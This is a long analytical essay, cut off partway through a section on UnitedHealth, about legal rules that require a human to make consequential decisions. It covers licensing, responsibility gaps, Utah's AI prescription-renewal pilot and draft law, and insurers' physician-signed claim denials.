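# Rules that keep consequential decisions with accountable people, and whether they hold as AI improves

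## What a human-decision requirement is and why laws contain one

A human-decision requirement is a law, professional rule or settled custom under which a decision counts only if a person makes or approves it. For example, a prescription must come from an authorized prescriber, and a criminal sentence must come from a judge. Many of these rules are older than computers and served to stop unqualified people from making such decisions. They now stop machines too, because software can produce much of what only qualified people used to produce, such as a diagnosis or a draft judgment.

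Nevada's rulings on contested unemployment claims are a modest example. A state official called a referee decides whether the claimant gets the benefit. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft the rulings by reading the hearing transcript and evidence and recommending that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on an Australian public-law blog, quotes a journalist's account of the referee's role. She reviews the recommendation and, if she agrees, signs and issues it. If she disagrees, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool could technically issue the ruling itself, but the plan reserves that step for the referee.

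She is a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. If the tool issued rulings while she watched and could stop it, she would be a *human on the loop*. People also use both phrases much more loosely. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that a typical definition requires only human input "at some level", which lets a vendor suggest oversight that nobody carries out.

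The referee has *accountability* if she must explain the ruling and others can sue, discipline, punish or remove her for it. An *override* is a ruling that departs from the recommendation. *Meaningful review* means that she has the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different decision, and *rubber-stamping* means that she approves the output without examining the case. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can turn review into rubber-stamping without anyone intending it. Nevada's plan tends to encourage rubber-stamping, because five minutes is very little time to review a hearing transcript and only disagreement triggers an investigation.

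People choose the data and design of every automated system, so a rule that requires only "some human involvement" would exclude almost none of them. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) concludes that such a right has content only if it requires a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified the individual.

### The forms the requirement takes

In *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) sorts the rules by what they specify. The examples below are his. The last column shows how much work each kind of rule leaves open to a machine.

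| What the law fixes | Example | What a machine may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Physicians, pharmacists and electricians need a licence | Help a licence-holder |
| Who must be present | US freight trains carry a crew of two | Possibly all of the work |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis | Everything up to the decision |
| Who controls the machine | Airliners fly with a pilot and a copilot | Most routine operation |
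| Who answers for the result | Company officers certify regulatory filings | The work and the choice, at the signer's risk |

Rinehart considers the licence the strongest form of human-decision requirement, because a machine cannot qualify for one by itself. He estimates that around a fifth of jobs need formal certification. That figure overstates how much work is closed to machines, since a licence-holder can use them. It also leaves out some people whom licences exclude along with the machines. For example, a federal court in North Carolina upheld a restriction on drone operators who made maps and models from their drones' measurements, which counted as unlicensed surveying.

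Rules about presence are often the easiest to recognize as policy choices. European countries run freight trains with one person aboard, and Rhode Island requires grocers to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. The forms can also combine, as with an airline pilot, who holds a licence, has to be on board and controls the aircraft.

### What the rules are for

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the usual thinking that if a machine errs, a person should be there to step in, correct it and absorb the responsibility. Correction and responsibility are two reasons for such rules, and there are at least three more. If machines made fewer mistakes than people, some of these reasons would weaken more than others.

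Catching errors is the only one of these reasons that depends directly on accuracy. When either a person or a predictive tool can do a task, Huq thinks the evidence often favours the tool. Much of that evidence concerns the *risk score*, a number that software computes from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a person reoffending or being harmed. One study he cites found that 20% of people released after domestic-violence arraignments offended again, and that a machine-led process could have cut that to 10%.

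When a machine makes better decisions than people, human review can do harm, because reviewers will overturn some correct outputs along with the wrong ones. Huq illustrates this with an example that doesn't involve computers. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts. The example only partly supports his point, because disparity is not the same as error. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and raised it when the AI was not.

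Some errors can't be detected from the data alone. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one official made the effort to investigate. A tool can be right more often than any official and still be wrong about her, so a human check has some value as long as the person can find information the tool lacks.

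Taylor's case also bears on the affected person's claim to be heard and to receive reasons. Huq doubts that this claim requires a human decision. He argues that courts and welfare offices already baffle the people who use them, and that a hurried official who ranks a stranger in public may offend her dignity more than an impersonal program would. He thinks the remaining case for a human decision may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, take the other side, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that arguments from the flaws of human judges leave out. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process.

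The right to challenge a decision still matters when error rates fall, because someone rejected by a 99%-accurate system still wants to know whether her case is among the 1% it gets wrong. But a human appeal after a machine decision might satisfy that right, and perhaps one day a machine that responds well to objections could too. Huq was writing mainly about predictive tools. A system like Nevada's can also draft reasons in prose, though they may not be the reasons that produced the outcome. Machines that can converse and explain could therefore weaken the case for a human hearing more than better accuracy does.

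Democratic legitimacy concerns who has the authority to decide, and a good record does not confer that authority. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate. Research on procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, links a hearing before an official to better compliance with the law afterwards, although Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a comment on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for decisions by AI.

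A human-decision requirement may also protect an occupation's income, though few legislatures would name that as their purpose. A licence limits who may compete, and *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, a McGill Law Journal article that defends well-designed licensing, acknowledges that critics attack licensing for its effect on the distribution of wealth. National Nurses United, an American union, has urged patients to insist on a registered nurse's judgment over a technological assessment. Its members gain if patients listen, whether or not the union is right about safety. The motive to protect income grows stronger as machines improve, because a machine threatens jobs only when it can do the work well.

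### Someone to sue or punish

Greater accuracy makes occasions for blame rarer, but someone must still answer for the mistakes that remain. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* explains that the law holds human professionals accountable in several ways. Licences certify competence, fiduciary duties require loyalty and care, malpractice suits make advisers pay for harm caused by bad advice, and disciplinary bodies can impose sanctions. Much of this could apply to machines, since a regulator could license a system in advance and an injured patient could sue its maker. Discipline would work less well, because the threat of sanctions changes a doctor's conduct but is unlikely to change a program's. A company with enough money can therefore provide compensation, but blame and punishment require a person.

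A machine that learns may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argues that we rightly hold someone responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. A machine that goes on learning in use has no fixed behaviour to specify. Neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do, so neither has the control that would make blame fair.

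One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and that was designed to produce false alarms rather than miss tumours. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismisses this remedy in a footnote because, with an expert at hand, nobody would need the machine. A machine can still be useful when experts are available, though. Nevada has referees and wants the tool anyway, because checking a draft takes less time than writing one. But the footnote does point to a lasting pressure on human-decision requirements, since every minute of real checking reduces the saving that justified the machine.

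Matthias concedes that society already uses insurance and taxes to cover the costs of some accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this is not acceptable in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they could not foresee every choice a learning system would make. The commander ordered the mission, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish him for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but understand too little to be held responsible themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone be answerable for each death.

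Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument outright and argues that nothing is wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. Sparrow allows that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he adds that the problem returns if the person who approves depends on a computer to identify the target.

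A referee who signs twelve rulings an hour is accepting responsibility for decisions she hasn't properly checked, and she may have had little say in it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators inferred from a misleading reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error, while the design of the control room and the managers' neglect of maintenance got less notice. Htin notes that after a self-driving Uber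 test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the family and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be to blame, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be. A human-decision requirement can solve the first problem by creating the second, because the law can then identify who signed off on a decision even if that person had no real chance to decide otherwise. By Matthias's test of control, it is fair to blame that person only if their review was meaningful.

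### What to ask of each rule

The wording of a rule therefore settles little, and three questions apply in every case. The first is what the rule requires and which of the five forms it takes. The second is what the required person does in practice, including how long she spends and how often she overrides the system. The third is what happened to the rule when the systems improved. Lawmakers may keep, narrow or repeal it, or a regulator may open a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary agreement that waives some rules for a company so that it can test a product under supervision.

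The answers depend heavily on what counts as replacement. In *full substitution*, the machine makes the decision and no person approves the individual case. In *partial substitution*, the machine does most of the work, and each decision involves fewer people or less of their time. A rule can completely prevent full substitution while barely limiting partial substitution. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, find both situations in the accounting profession. Indian law requires a human auditor to sign off on a statutory audit, but in routine bookkeeping, AI tools increasingly read the invoices, reconcile the accounts and pre-fill the tax returns, while the accountant mostly validates and signs. By Nevada's figures, referees could sign thirty-six rulings in the three hours that one used to take.

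## Medical licensing and Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system handle part of renewing a prescription, a decision that normally only licence-holders may make. State law in the US reserves certain acts, such as diagnosing an illness or prescribing a drug, for people with a licence. Each licence has a *scope of practice*, meaning the acts that its holder may perform. For example, a physical therapist may generally plan a patient's exercises but not prescribe painkillers. Anyone who performs a reserved act without the right licence commits the offence of unlicensed practice, even if the patient gets the right treatment.

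An applicant for a medical licence must have a degree, complete supervised training and pass the licensing examinations. Legislatures wrote these conditions for human beings, so a program cannot apply, and a company that lets its program prescribe alone risks penalties for unlicensed practice. A model that outperformed every doctor in the state would still be unlicensed, so the licensing requirement can survive improvements in AI that would undermine a rule based only on safety.

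Other professions exclude outsiders in the same way. In the North Carolina drone-mapping case, the surveying rule required the operators to have a licence however accurate their drones were. In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a consumer program for drawing up wills and contracts, amounted to the unauthorized practice of law. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the statute to exempt software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. So even when a licensing rule applies regardless of how well a machine performs, legislators can quickly change the rule if they want to allow the machine.

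Legislators also change who a licence covers. Utah has extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. A Utah pharmacist can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. The state had therefore accepted that some refills don't need a doctor before it considered letting AI renew prescriptions.

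### The agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic, an American company, has run a free medical chatbot since 2023 and sells video visits with doctors for $39. It proposed to automate routine prescription renewals in Utah, where the legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the contract the parties signed in October 2025. It runs for twelve months, and the state may extend it once by up to twelve more.

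In the contract, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws, promises not to act against the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the agreed limits. The contract does not give the program a licence. The division also promises not to enforce some duties of telehealth providers, such as keeping medical records and making them available to patients.

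Under another clause, the division will not discipline a doctor working for Doctronic for relying on the AI if she is only the named prescriber on its renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. The name on a prescription normally identifies someone the licensing authority can punish, but this clause removes most of that threat for the named doctor.

Patients harmed by a renewal can still sue, and Utah cannot waive federal law. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on two agencies choosing not to enforce existing rules.

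To renew a prescription, a patient verifies her identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds US dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests, and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

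The contract lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose.

It is doubtful that the program excludes drugs that need monitoring. In the same memorandum, the office wants current laboratory results on file before any renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also wants Doctronic to drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. All five drugs were on a list that clinical experts had already reviewed and shortened for the state. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy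 boards had publicly raised concerns about several medicines on that list.

Under the contract, doctors review fewer renewals, and review them later, as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

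Some published accounts differ from the contract. Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but under the contract the review covers 250 patients in total. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but under the contract they must check every case.

In phase one, the doctor is a human in the loop. In phase two, she no longer takes part in the decision, since a patient may have taken the first pills before she reviews the case. In phase three, the AI would fully replace the doctor for at least 90% of renewals.

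How much patients would lose from AI renewals depends on how carefully doctors review renewals now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinics where a covering doctor approves refill requests from a queue and gives each one little attention, although it concedes that national data on this are limited. If this is right, requiring a licensed doctor's approval has not reliably meant that a doctor considers each renewal carefully.

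The office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose can depend on changes in kidney function or blood pressure that a dispensing record doesn't show. It considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's health record or provide a free video visit with a doctor. It recommended only encouraging patients to accept one or the other, because it worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults.

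### What the reviewing doctors found

In May 2026 the state published data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor.

Fierce Healthcare reports two figures for how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. When she wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure therefore includes renewals on which the doctors disagreed, and adding more reviewers could never lower it.

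Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 66 of these, and in about two cases neither doctor would approve the renewal. The AI would escalate the other 28 requests, and doctors would find that caution appropriate in about 19 cases and excessive in about nine. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well suit patients, but fewer cases would then reach a doctor for a decision.

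The reviewers questioned one recommendation in eleven, which suggests they weren't approving renewals automatically, so their agreement with the rest is some evidence that the AI's recommendations were sound. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which made it hard for them to notice a question it should have asked. Their agreement also doesn't show that patients did well on the drugs. The sample was small, since phase one covers only 250 patients, although some of them renewed several prescriptions. The state has started an independent review.

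About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits are part of later phases.

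As far as published accounts show, no renewal has yet gone out without a doctor's approval. The state's status page and Fierce Healthcare both place the pilot in phase one. The latest account, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026), reports that a doctor still approves every recommendation before it reaches the pharmacy. Origo is a Hungarian outlet and so a distant source for events in Utah, but its report agrees with the others.

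Much of the coverage gives a different impression. TechTarget, for example, says the AI renews prescriptions autonomously, which describes the plan better than the practice so far. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors are still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work", so for now the AI partly replaces them.

### Who would pay for a mistake

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the harm it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it to them. Doctronic says it holds a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, though its contract with Utah does not require one.

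Insurance helps a patient only if her claim can succeed, and Doctronic tried to rule out such claims in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Doctronic also denied any doctor–patient relationship in the terms and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which would usually be $200 at $4 a renewal.

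In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes an ordinary doctor to malpractice claims. If the clause and the cap had stayed, patients would have had very little prospect of compensation, even though the company was insured. The state had also agreed not to discipline the named doctor.

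### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state's licensing division, learned of the pilot only after the system was live. On April 20, 2026, eleven of its fourteen members wrote to the state to call for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They feared that the AI would authorize refills without the necessary clinical oversight. According to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board also argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care.

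The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. They described the board's role as advisory and complained that its members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

This reply relies on the human review that the pilot is meant to phase out, so it is reasonable for phase one but doesn't address phase three. The officials promised that phase two would begin only after phase one had shown consistent safety. But the contract sets no pass mark for any of the measures it lists, such as how often doctors agree with the AI.

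The board has a financial interest in the matter, since most of its members are clinicians and cheap automatic renewals could take paid visits away from their profession. Its complaint about procedure is still valid. The state consulted several medical professionals before the launch, but it set aside part of the licensing law for doctors without first asking the board that advises it on licensing doctors.

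Other organizations sided with the board. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 18, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist the provider, and that it had written nothing for AI that acts autonomously. At the same meeting, James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, reminded his colleagues that the discussion had begun with how to do this, not whether to. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

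On October 5, 2026, Utah expanded the program by announcing three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. In one, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor disorders. In another, August AI will renew existing prescriptions, starting with about 148 lower-risk drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

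The third company, Nolla Health, is allowed to issue first-time prescriptions, which Doctronic's contract forbids. These prescriptions are for topical acne drugs and are based on photographs of the patient's face. At first, two doctors will review every prescription before it goes out.

The newer contracts also address some criticisms of the first. August AI's contract has clearer liability provisions and better links to health records, and outside evaluators will test the products. The state will reduce doctors' review of Nolla Health's AI only if the AI agrees with them at least 95% of the time and never misses a patient who should not get the drug. Under the same 95% threshold, Doctronic's system would fail on the 91% figure and pass on the 97% figure, so the choice of measure could determine when doctors stop reviewing its decisions.

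### Utah's draft law

On November 24, 2026, the AI office and a state legislator, Dave Shallenberger, published draft language for a permanent law. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session and has no bill number, and the office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft in detail.

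The draft sorts clinical AI by what it can do before a clinician decides. An *assistive* system may write notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must decide before any clinical action follows. A *directive* system acts under a pre-approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action afterwards. An *integrated autonomous* system can diagnose patients, treat them or write prescriptions without meaningful human review of its output. Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox contract like Doctronic's, so outside such contracts a clinician in Utah would still have to make the decision.

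A great deal then depends on what counts as meaningful review. Under the draft, a licensed provider must assess what the system produced for each individual patient before the patient receives it, and must have the power to alter or refuse it. Five practices would not qualify:

- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that the paperwork has no gaps
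- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- reviewing with too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand

By this standard, the later phases of the Doctronic pilot would involve no meaningful review, because doctors would see renewals only afterwards or in samples. A human on the loop would not satisfy the rule either.

The limit on workload is the most ambitious part of the definition because it would require that the signer had a fair chance to disagree, while most human-decision requirements can be met with a signature alone. But someone would have to decide how many outputs an hour are too many, a question that also arises when doctors sign insurance denials. Many doctors who renew prescriptions without AI would also fail this test if the office's description of refill queues is accurate.

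Proper review on this scale also needs staff. Nonalgorithmic asks who in a health system would do it all, and the draft doesn't make the work cheaper. Companies that can't afford the review would have a reason to apply for a sandbox contract, which allows less of it.

The draft is stricter about liability than the contract with Doctronic. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Those in control would include the developer and anyone else with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system, so a hospital that configures one might also be liable. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of these parties, and no sandbox contract could waive malpractice liability.

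These provisions would narrow the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the law would identify a defendant before any harm occurred. Some transport laws likewise move liability to a company. The provisions would also remove one reason for keeping a doctor, because patients could sue a developer able to pay damages and would not need a doctor's signature to establish who was liable. The remaining reasons would be that doctors catch errors and can be disciplined through their licences.

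The draft would require hospitals to record each AI tool's version and class, the patients it serves, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review it, who hears about failures, and who answers legal claims. Hospitals also could not require clinicians to use a tool as a condition of employment or payment, so a clinician who distrusts a tool could work without it, at least in principle.

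### Bills to admit or exclude clinical AI

Utah's sandbox suspends the licensing rule one company at a time. H.R. 238, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would instead let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has cleared or approved it. The bill would settle whether an AI system can meet the federal prescription requirement, which Utah's contracts leave open and which Holland & Knight list among the constraints that no state can alter.

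The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, circulates model laws for states to copy. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would recognize the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" as a type of health care provider, with its own advisory board and sandbox. ALEC posts such drafts before its members debate and vote on them, so posting one does not mean ALEC endorses it. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has its own model bill, and a bill in Iowa takes the same position.

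Utah's officials have considered a similar model, based on physicians' licences, in slides where they also ask for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. If a machine could earn a licence, licensing would no longer require a human to make the decision. It could still be an effective control, and in one respect a stronger one, because withdrawing a system's licence would stop it across the whole state, while a sanction against a doctor stops only that doctor.

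Legal permission won't bring autonomous AI into medical practice if nobody pays for it. US insurers usually pay for a clinician's work at each visit, while an autonomous system costs a lot to build and very little per use. Senator Bill Cassidy has published a discussion draft under which Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Utah's draft would confine that kind of AI to the sandbox. In July 2026, before Cassidy's draft, Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for software-based services, covering 21 billing codes, including software that interprets electrocardiograms.

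Illinois, by contrast, has since 2025 barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. A therapist may use AI for administrative support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. Maine also limits AI therapy. H.R. 238, the model bills and Cassidy's draft are still proposals, unlike the Illinois law.

These measures also concern different kinds of work, so a state could adopt both policies without contradicting itself. Utah started with a repetitive task that doctors may already do with little attention, while Illinois protected a treatment that consists largely of talking to another person. The permissive bills go much further than Utah's first pilot, though, because a recognized AI provider could do more than renew prescriptions.

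### Whether a doctor should defer to the machine

Where a doctor must still decide, malpractice law affects her choice of when to override the AI. Under Utah's draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. The law would presume that a clinician who acts on a wrong output met the standard, provided that nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect a doctor who rejects an output that turns out to be right.

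Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might see such a doctor in two experiments, which Nonalgorithmic summarizes. In one, 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but only 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

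In the other experiment, the researchers varied whether the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, or both before and after. About 75% of participants sided against the radiologist who read it once, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

Overriding a correct AI raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to act on a flag she believes is wrong. Accepting a false alarm is probably less risky, because it often leads to another test, while a missed bleed can kill. But the study used written cases, and real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The results may also not apply to prescriptions, where approving the AI's recommendation can itself hurt the patient.

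Jurors excused the radiologist when they knew that the AI was wrong half the time. If false alarms became rare as systems improved, jurors would probably be less willing to excuse her. Overriding the AI would then be riskier for the doctor, though she would also have fewer good reasons to do it. She and her lawyer can cite the error rate only if they know it. A federal rule that takes effect on December 28, 2026, ends the requirement that certified health record systems disclose how their predictive tools perform. Utah's draft would have hospitals obtain that information before they use a tool.

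A hospital could protect its radiologists by having them read every scan both before and after they see the AI's output. They would then have their own judgment to compare with the AI's, which is also a good safeguard against automation bias. But each scan would need two readings instead of one, so the hospital would pay for the AI without saving any of the radiologists' time. Doctronic's reviewers start from a recommendation the AI has already made, which takes less time.

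## Insurance denials that a doctor must sign

Utah's draft would disqualify a review in which the clinician has too many outputs to judge or too little time. American health insurers show what can happen to review without such a limit. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. The usual ground is that the treatment was not *medically necessary*, meaning that the patient's condition did not call for it. The insurer employs this doctor, called a medical director. Software may approve a claim alone because the requirement covers only denials.

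Traditionally, a patient's doctor or laboratory submits a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. A nurse at the insurer screens it, and then the medical director examines the patient's records, applies the coverage policy and decides. Former executives told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Checking a claim for a cheap test could therefore cost more than paying it, and Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used to pay many such claims without reviewing them.

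### Cigna's batch denials

More than a decade ago, Alan Muney, a former pediatrician then working for Cigna, and his team listed the illnesses for which the company would cover each test and procedure. A system called PxDx (for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks the codes on each claim against this list. Cigna automatically pays claims that match, and the system marks the rest for denial and sends them to a medical director, who signs denials in batches with an electronic signature. The patient gets a letter under that doctor's name. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

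In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used the PxDx system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours, and the 121,000 issued by one director would take roughly one working week. A former Cigna doctor described submitting fifty denials in ten seconds.

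Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have revealed one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second denial is more worrying for rules that require a human decision, because that doctor upheld the mistake even though he or she was reviewing a single case and cited the patient's records.

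Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) from a California class action, the company argues that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services, and that directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It also told ProPublica that PxDx applies only after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

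By Cigna's own description, the director sees little information that the program did not already use, so she has little basis for disagreeing with it. PxDx is also a very simple program, so an insurer could reduce the doctor's role to signing long before any machine could read a medical record.

The savings depended on keeping the review short. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after its officials estimated in 2014 that the company would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a full review costs a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing each of these claims properly. Under a rule that actually made doctors examine every case, the company would probably have kept paying for the test.

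Doctors had more time for *prior authorization*, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for each request. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

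UnitedHealth's case involves a more sophisticated tool and decisions about care the patient is still receiving. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for patients in *Medicare Advantage*, the private plans that the US government pays to cover Medicare patients. NaviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care she will need. A care coordinator follows the patient, and a medical director reviews the case before the insurer stops paying.

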